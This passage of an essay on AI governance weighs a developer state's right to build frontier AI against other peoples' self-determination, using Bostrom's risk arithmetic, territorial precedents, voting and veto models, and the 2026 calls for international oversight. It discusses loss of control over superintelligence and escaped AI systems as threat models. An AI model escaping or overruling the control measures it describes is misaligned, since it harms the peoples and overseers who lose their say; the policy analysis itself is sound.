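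Katzke and Futerman need a weaker premise, that racing carries a real chance of war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home. They call the resulting situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each should hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and race only if it expects the other to race. A prisoner's dilemma is worse, because each side gains by racing whatever the other does. The numbers are invented, and a government confident of winning safely would give racing alone more than 10 points, which would put it back in a prisoner's dilemma.

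Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize competition but don't recommend a race to superintelligence. They think a state that let AI systems do AI research at full speed, without people, would very probably lose control of them. They describe several powers taking that chance at once as "global Russian roulette". They want states to compete in other ways, such as making chips and drones domestically, and to deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage.

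Rivalry is a good reason to keep up with a competitor and to refuse to stop alone, but a much worse reason to pull ahead. It also gives the developer state a reason to offer to stop if its rival stops, and to let the rival verify that it has stopped. A government that cited Chinese competition but refused to make such an offer would be relying on a danger it was helping to prolong.

### Would affected peoples accept the gamble?

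The developer state might say that affected peoples have the most to gain. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The illness is the human condition, since disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence, he supposes, could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that building it immediately kills everyone, then building it raises life expectancy when

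(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If the gain were only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a safer launch. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. If he is right, a rich country that delayed AI for safety might be wronging poorer peoples rather than protecting them.

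However, having a reason to accept a gamble is different from accepting it. Surgeons presume consent when an unconscious patient would die before anyone could ask, but affected peoples can be asked, and most have governments that could answer. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He calls it paternalism to decide for other people that they would accept a high chance of death in return for a very long life, and he guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. That would be much better than not asking, though a few large countries could supply much of the majority, and it would not require any votes from a small country such as Tuvalu.

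A surgical patient also gets the whole benefit of the operation. Bostrom leaves aside whether citizens of the leading country would gain more from AI than everyone else, but the history of HIV treatment suggests they might. Effective drug combinations became available in 1996 at around $10,000 a year. Most Africans with the virus had to wait the better part of a decade or longer for treatment, and millions died. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) raises a similar concern about advanced AI. New technology has often made countries in the Global South more dependent on others, and many people there hardly appear in the data used to train AI systems.

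Bostrom's calculation includes only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves unborn generations for later work, though they too belong to a people. The calculation also omits self-government, so a Kenyan's 1,400-year life under foreign rule would count as a complete success. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

Bostrom's more detailed models also support more caution than the 97 per cent figure does, since that figure only compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. In models where the danger falls as safety research continues, it is often best to wait, usually for less than ten years. He also favours a short pause once the system exists, so that researchers can test it and delay further if the results are bad. A state in a close race might feel unable to pause. If specialised AI produced an effective treatment for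 ageing, Bostrom thinks people could reasonably wait considerably longer for superintelligence.

The benefits could still matter a great deal as terms of a real agreement. If a developer state bound itself in advance to share medicines and revenue with Kenya, Kenyans might well agree. A state that is confident they would agree has little reason not to ask them.

### Five tests

All four arguments have some force, so it is still necessary to weigh the two claims. Five questions help:

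- What would each side lose by giving way: one option, or its capacity to choose at all?
- Could it recover what it had lost?
- Can the developer state keep the effects within its own borders?
- Is there a less risky route to the same end?
- Does the risk answer a real threat?

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. If a state can reliably keep the effects within its own borders, other peoples have almost no claim to weigh against the state's, whatever the other answers are. A real threat supports the developer state's claim only if its programme reduces that threat.

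| Test | Modest national model | Frontier programme with strong safeguards | Race to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss if it stops | Some control over its own language and services | Growth and medical progress, at least for a time | One option, unless a rival goes on |
| Affected peoples' loss if it goes wrong | Little | Possibly their capacity to choose | Their capacity to choose, perhaps even if it goes right |
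| Reversible? | Yes, for both | A delay mostly is; a catastrophe may not be | A delay mostly is; a catastrophe or lasting domination may not be |
| Confined? | Largely | Not yet reliably | No |
| Less risky route? | Hardly needed | Specialised systems; slower releases | Verified mutual restraint |
| Real threat? | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Disease; a rival's progress | A rival's race, which it makes worse |
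| Balance | Developer state | Close | Affected peoples |

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) gives an example of the modest kind, a farming assistant for rural Kenya. It would run on a phone without an internet connection, using a small model trained on local soils, crops and weather. A foreign ban would take a useful tool from Kenyans and make almost nobody safer, so no other people's consent is needed. But this depends on what the model can do, not on its size. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist, because terrorists could use them to engineer pathogens. Even a small model with those skills would endanger everyone.

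The middle case is the hardest. Suppose a state builds the most capable systems in the world, but lets foreign inspectors examine them and stops when tests go badly. It has also accepted outside checks that prevent it from using the systems to overrule other countries. If it stopped altogether, its people would lose some years of growth and medical progress. They could make up much of this later, although people who died in the meantime could not. Continuing would expose affected peoples to a small chance of a far greater loss. The programme is defensible on these facts, at least where specialised systems could not deliver the same benefits.

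Without the inspectors, the affected peoples' claim would outweigh the developer state's, even if the systems were just as safe, because other peoples would again have to trust the judgement of the government that wants to go ahead. Their claim would also be stronger if the state could no longer stop, for instance because its economy had come to depend on the next release.

The number of releases matters too. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent chance of human extinction for the possible benefits of AI. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A developer state therefore has to justify the combined risk of all the systems it plans to build, and Kenyans also have to count the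 risk from systems that other countries are building.

In a race to superintelligence, the affected peoples have the stronger claim on nearly all the tests. By not racing, the developer state would give up one option, and Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead over China without racing for superintelligence. If there is a race, other peoples could lose their capacity to choose, whether the winner loses control of the superintelligence or keeps control and overrules them. A rival does pose a threat to the developer state, but racing gives the rival more reason to race.

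Even a real threat can justify only a limited risk. Scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Katzke and Futerman quote his reason: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He judged even a terrible loss of freedom to be less bad than extinction, presumably because people might one day win their freedom back. Not everyone will agree with him, but a government that would risk a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to avoid falling behind China is accepting a risk more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

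The developer state could have a stronger claim if a rival had refused every verifiable offer to stop and was months away from a superintelligence that it meant to use against others. If the developer state could also build one much more safely, and had bound itself to give up the resulting power, affected peoples might have good reason to want it to build one first. The developer state would need strong evidence for all of this, and governments have misjudged their rivals before. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful.

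### Countries that want to build later

Many poorer countries want to build AI themselves, so they have an interest on both sides of this argument. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) describes how governments from India to Brazil have made sovereignty a goal of AI policy, often to protect their culture and their independence from foreign technology. Richer countries that don't lead in AI have similar worries. South Koreans began developing their own language models partly because OpenAI's GPT-4 had described the ownership of the Dokdo islets as disputed with Japan, which contradicts their government's position. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that Africans have every reason to insist on sovereignty now, after colonial states and later technology companies undermined it for so long.

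These countries could see international limits on AI as a way to stop them from advancing. Many proposed rules apply to systems above a certain amount of computing power. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), such thresholds amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South, because they hinder local developers and force countries to rent AI from richer ones. This is a scholarly argument rather than a government's official position, but the fear has a precedent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and barred all its other members from having them. India refused to join, and its politicians later called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and "small pariah states", and governments outside the great powers may wonder who would decide which states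 are pariahs.

Under the five tests, these countries would get a good part of what they want. Models for local languages, clinics and farms pass easily. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats AI sovereignty as a matter of degree, and a country could increase its control over its data and public services without building a frontier system.

A ceiling on the most dangerous systems would also stop the leading states first. Training a frontier model can cost more than 100 million dollars, as *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* notes, so few poor countries are close to any likely ceiling. Having no ceiling could entrench the present order much more than a ceiling would, because the first state to build superintelligence might be able to prevent any other state from building it.

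But a ceiling would be unfair if the leaders could keep more powerful systems they had already built. Later entrants could reasonably ask that the ceiling cover existing systems too, and that they get help with the uses of AI that remain allowed. They would also have reason to want these promises to be enforceable, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament and all five still have nuclear weapons.

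Permission to build does not guarantee independence either. Yew and colleagues compare the companies that now sell governments "sovereign" data centres and language models to the American and British oil companies that obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. A government can own a data centre and still depend on a foreign supplier for chips, updates and the engineers who understand it.

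A country that starts late has no special permission to endanger others. If India began its own race to superintelligence, Nepalis could make the same complaint against India that Indians can now make against the United States. India could fairly answer the United States by pointing out that Americans took the risk first, but that would not answer Nepalis, who had not taken it.

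## How conflicts between self-determination claims are settled

If Nepalis can accuse India of risking their future, and Indians can accuse the United States of the same, someone has to decide whose claim prevails. Governments and courts have settled conflicts between self-determination claims before, usually over who should govern a territory.

### Three disputes over territory

The Åland Islands lie in the Baltic Sea between Sweden and Finland. The islanders speak Swedish, but Sweden lost the islands to Russia in 1809, together with Finland. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders asked to rejoin Sweden, and in an unofficial poll in 1919 more than 95 per cent of those who voted supported this. The Finns had just exercised their own right to self-determination and did not want to give up part of their country. In 1920 Britain took the dispute to the League of Nations, the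 forerunner of the UN.

In 1921 the League's investigators recommended that Finland keep the Åland Islands but guarantee the islanders' way of life, and the League's Council agreed. Finland promised that island schools would teach in Swedish, restricted land purchases by outsiders and made newcomers wait five years before voting in local elections. The islanders' parliament could complain to the Council if Finland broke its word. The investigators added that if Finland refused to give guarantees, they would advise letting the islanders vote on leaving Finland. Finland's claim to govern the islands therefore depended partly on how it treated the people who lived there. The League dissolved in 1946, but Åland is still autonomous.

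In October 1995 voters in Quebec rejected independence by about one percentage point. The Canadian government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether the province could secede unilaterally. The Court ruled in 1998 that it could not, but that the rest of Canada could not ignore a clear majority for independence on a clear question. Such a vote would oblige both sides to negotiate in good faith, though not to reach an agreement. The judges left politicians to decide what counted as a clear majority, and in 2000 the Canadian and Quebec parliaments passed conflicting laws about it. The Cree of northern Quebec had held their own referendum a few days before the province's, and about 96 per cent of voters chose to stay in Canada. The judges said that negotiators would have to take Indigenous interests into account, but they did not decide whether the Cree could keep their land in Canada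 if Quebec left.

In Northern Ireland the two sides disagreed about which people held the right to self-determination. Irish nationalists thought the whole island should decide its future together, while unionists thought Northern Ireland could decide for itself to stay in the United Kingdom. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, Ireland can unite only with the consent of majorities in both parts of the island. Until then Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom, and whichever state governs it must treat both communities impartially. Voters approved the agreement on the same day, by 71 per cent in the north and 94 per cent in the south. A British minister must call a vote on unity if a majority for it seems likely, but the negotiators did not specify how the minister should judge this.

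The Åland rule would let a developer state continue its AI programme as long as other peoples had guarantees that an outside body could enforce. Keeping AI chips in a country that the United States does not control, as Patell and Guest suggest, would be such a guarantee. The Quebec rule would require the developer state to negotiate with peoples that clearly objected, and the Irish rule would forbid it to go ahead until they agreed.

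All three disputes were easier to settle because they concerned territory. Everyone knew which places and voters were involved, and the parties could divide powers over a place between two governments, which they could not do with an escaped AI system. Territorial settlements can also be revisited. Northern Ireland can vote again seven years after rejecting unity, whereas a people that had lost its institutions to an AI system might never get another vote. Each dispute also had only a few parties, and they accepted somebody's authority to settle it, as Sweden did when it complied with a League decision it disliked.

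### Limiting each right by everyone else's

Governments could recognise only those uses of self-determination that every people could make at once. The philosopher Hillel Steiner developed this idea for individuals in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). He calls rights "compossible" if people can perform all the duties that go with them. Two choirs cannot both have a right to the same hall at the same time, because the owner could not do his duty to both. Steiner argues that only rights over separate things are guaranteed to be compossible, as when one choir has the hall on Fridays and the other on Saturdays.

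Under this rule, no people has a right to a decisive strategic advantage. Only one state at a time can have the power to overrule all the others, so peoples with equal rights cannot all be entitled to it. But all peoples can use AI in their own hospitals, so a people's right to do that would rank above any state's wish for supremacy.

The rule is less helpful with accidents, because if a dangerous programme goes well, every people can keep governing itself and the rights turn out to have been compatible. Steiner's separate domains also resemble the separate spheres of authority that Young criticised. They work for church halls and farmland, but an AI system that can reach any computer on the internet does not stay within one people's domain.

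We could extend the rule to risks by asking what would happen if every state took the same risk. If each of the UN's 193 members ran a programme with an independent 1 per cent chance of destroying every society, the chance of avoiding that outcome would be about 14 per cent. Keeping the combined risk to 1 per cent would limit each state to a risk of about 1 in 19,000.

A developer state would object that most countries will never build frontier AI, so dividing the risk by 193 is needlessly strict. But if the state used the shares of countries too poor to build anything, it would be profiting from their poverty. It could offer to buy their shares instead, much as companies buy permits to emit carbon dioxide, and a country such as Tuvalu could refuse to sell. The larger problem is that the rule doesn't specify how high the total risk should be, which is what developer states and affected peoples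 mostly disagree about.

### Proportionality

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test when one right conflicts with another or with a public aim. A government that limits a right must show that its aim is legitimate, that the measure helps to achieve it and that no less harmful measure would work as well. Judges then weigh the benefit against the damage. The five tests for weighing the developer state's claim against that of the affected peoples work in a similar way.

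The final comparison is difficult in AI cases because American economic growth and Kenyan self-government have no common unit. But a court doesn't need one to ask whether a less harmful measure was available. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for 30 days before it told the Australian government. Telling the government sooner would have burdened the company very little, so the delay was disproportionate whatever value anyone puts on Australian self-determination.

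But a proportionality test needs a judge who is independent of the parties, as Canada's Supreme Court is of the governments whose measures it reviews. If the US government applied the test to its own programme, it would probably find the programme proportionate, and Kenya's government might just as predictably find it disproportionate.

### Consent and vetoes

Free, prior and informed consent could give affected peoples stronger protection, because it might let them stop a programme. Article 19 of the 2007 UN declaration on Indigenous peoples requires a state to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions before adopting a law or administrative measure that may affect them. Article 32 imposes a similar duty before a state approves a project that affects their lands or resources, such as a mine, and requires fair redress for the damage.

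Both articles require the state to consult "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about whether it may go ahead if consultation fails. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote in 2009 that the declaration does not confer a general veto. But he thought a significant and direct impact on a people's life or territory created a strong presumption against going ahead without their agreement. His reasoning would give a people something close to a veto over a programme that could end their society, since no impact could be greater.

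The declaration, however, deals with a state and the peoples living in it, and a mine usually affects a few communities. A frontier AI programme might need everyone's agreement. Suppose that each of the 193 member states has a veto and that each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that they all agree is 0.99 multiplied by itself 193 times:

0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent

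If each state has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all agree is about 1 in 20,000.

| Chance that each state refuses | Expected refusals | All 193 agree, deciding independently | All agree, deciding as ten blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | 99% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 14% | 90% |
| 5% | 9.7 | 0.005% | 60% |

Governments follow allies and neighbours rather than deciding independently, so the last column gives the results if they formed ten blocs that each decided as one. But a veto gives every government a reason to hold out for a better offer. And if governments had to approve each new model separately, ten releases in a row would have only about a one in seven chance of getting through, even if each government had just a 0.1 per cent chance of refusing each model.

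Governments can refuse a programme for reasons other than danger, such as rivalry or money, so 193 vetoes would block a safe programme nearly as often as a dangerous one. A supporter of vetoes could reply that nobody should build something this dangerous until everyone agrees, and that a refusal only leaves things as they are, as it does in Northern Ireland. This would be a good reply if governments refused only dangerous programmes.

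### Majorities, weighted votes and compensation

In 1996 India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. A majority of states can adopt a treaty over one government's objection, but they cannot make a powerful state comply.

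Majority rule would at least prevent most deadlocks. Under a two-thirds rule, stopping a programme would take refusals from 65 of the 193 states. But the result depends on how votes are allocated. With one vote per state, the 97 least populous states could outvote the rest in a simple majority vote, despite having well under a tenth of the world's people. With votes in proportion to population, India and China together would have more than a third of the total. Tuvalu could be outvoted under either system, and if the Kenyan parliament cannot consent to death on a Kenyan's behalf, other countries can hardly consent to the end of Tuvalu on its behalf.

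Weighted voting can favour whoever sets the weights. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend largely on the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and since the most important decisions need 85 per cent, it can block them alone. A similar formula for AI, with votes based on computing power, would give the states developing AI control over decisions meant to restrain their own programmes.

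The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fairer model. Since 1990, its members have been able to use a two-thirds vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided the vote includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind even members that voted against them, although in practice members have decided by consensus. A rule for AI could require separate majorities of developer states and of all other states, much as the Good Friday Agreement requires consent on both sides of the border. But there are only two leading developer states, so a majority of that group might require both, which would give each a veto.

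A developer state might also pay for consent. Compensation could be reasonable for losses that money can largely repair, such as the cost of protecting a power grid against AI agents. It is much less reliable for graver losses, even when there are survivors to compensate. In 1986 the United States paid the Marshall Islands $150 million in full settlement of claims from nuclear testing. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid. The islanders had accepted a fixed sum before anyone knew the full extent of the damage, and affected peoples would be in the same position if they sold their consent to frontier AI today.

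### Joint institutions

Young's joint bodies of equal members would give neither side the decision. Åland has had something like this for a century. The Åland Delegation examines the islands' laws and gives opinions on disputes over who may legislate about what. The Finnish government and the Åland parliament each appoint half of its ordinary members.

Argentina and Brazil did the same for a more dangerous technology. Each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and in 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Both countries kept nuclear power, and they don't have to rely on each other's word.

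Each of these governments had an interest in letting the other in because it gained access in return. The United States and China could make such a bargain over AI. Kenya has no frontier laboratory to open to American inspectors, so it would need another way to gain a say, such as a coalition of countries that supply chips, minerals or customers. A body that included only developer states might reduce the danger while still excluding the same peoples from its decisions.

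A joint body could also use the other methods, applying a proportionality test, with inspectors to check the facts, and deciding by separate majorities. Its most useful power would probably be to order a pause of a few months when a developer could not show that a system was safe. A temporary pause would not settle Americans' future for them, and the developer state could not simply overrule it. Even with equal membership, however, the developer state could block a pause if the programme were allowed to continue after a tied vote.

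### The Security Council and the International Court

The Security Council can bind every UN member. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued at the September meeting that frontier AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Council has made general rules about such dangers before, as in 2004, when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions, so it could order India to stop an AI programme but not the United States or China.

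The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but permanent members have seldom followed this rule. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever one of them casts a veto. If a state that develops AI vetoed a resolution on AI, it would therefore face public objections, but it would not have to change its vote.

Every state has one vote in the General Assembly. In September, 128 of the 194 speakers in its general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Assembly can't compel a state that develops AI to do anything, but a majority can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Such a request needs neither a permanent member's support nor the kind of state consent that was missing in the East Timor case. The Assembly could ask what a state owes to other peoples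 when it develops AI that might end their self-government. The Court's 2025 climate opinion discussed self-determination only briefly, and the judges could say more about it in an opinion on technology.

The International Court of Justice might also avoid the hardest question. In its 1996 opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the judges split 7–7, and the Court declined, by its president's casting vote, to say definitively whether such threat or use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A state developing AI would claim to be in much the same situation if it feared a rival's superintelligence. An opinion also takes time. The UN General Assembly asked for the climate opinion in March 2023 and received it in July 2025, and AI companies released several generations of models in between.

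### The call by 22 leaders

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council meeting, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, proposed a new institution in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stubb's office published the call and a press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), according to which 22 leaders from 20 countries signed. The numbers differ because two signatories were Finnish and one was Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

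The signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders. No permanent member of the Security Council signed. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists Japan and India among the other countries that did not sign.

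The leaders called on companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and countries in all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenyans could then judge a foreign laboratory's evidence with advice they trusted. They also urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". But the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026).

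A duty to convene resembles the duty to negotiate that the Canadian court described. The developer state would have to meet the governments whose peoples it endangered, but it could still leave without an agreement. If governments met only after a laboratory had trained a system that could escape, the danger would already exist. The threshold for convening would therefore have to be low enough for them to meet before the dangerous training run, and inspectors would have to be able to detect when a company was approaching that threshold.

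Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency is a more encouraging model for verification than for equality between countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. The agency reports violations to the Security Council, where those five have vetoes. Affected peoples need nearly the opposite arrangement, with the closest inspection in the countries that have the most powerful AI systems.

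The American government shows no interest in international oversight of AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump explained his reluctance to cooperate more closely on AI: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), which reports the remark, adds that China did not sign the call for oversight either but is not opposed to oversight within the UN. The two governments agreed only on a hotline for serious incidents, and China has founded its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) concludes that neither power intends to slow down and that the rest of the world has no part in their conversation.

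Supporters of the call have several ways to continue without Washington. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed it, and ITWeb reports that he wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. In a framework convention, states accept general duties first and negotiate detailed protocols later, as they did for the ozone layer and the climate. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* gives even a self-interested government a reason to cooperate, because it may be unable to protect its own citizens alone.

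The main development since September is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France organized on 9 November. Its signatories cite the September call and the Security Council meeting as groundwork, and commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. France signed, together with Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, so a permanent member of the Security Council now supports at least this part of the effort. But Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Australia, which had all joined the September call, did not sign.

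Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the declaration covers some American laboratories even though the American government did not join. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when something goes wrong, but nobody has explained how to enforce this. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) notes that the companies have no shared limits on risk and that Google and Meta did not sign. Such promises give an affected people some information and perhaps some safety, but no say in how much danger is acceptable. Three days later Britain, which has signed neither text, agreed with Norway to look for ways their initiatives could support cooperation in international bodies, according to the Cabinet Office's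 *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks seeking a global agreement is a distraction. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he objects that negotiations would take years while the companies carried on. He wants European and American authorities to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Enforcement would be quicker, and governments could negotiate at the same time. But it depends on who has jurisdiction and whose market companies are unwilling to lose, which gives the European Union leverage that Kenya lacks.

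The governments that signed the September call also differ in how much pressure they can put on a developer state. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government can refuse to license their export. If the Netherlands withheld the machines until developer states accepted inspections, chipmakers could not easily replace them. Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold, so it would depend on the Dutch to bargain for Kenyan interests as well as their own.
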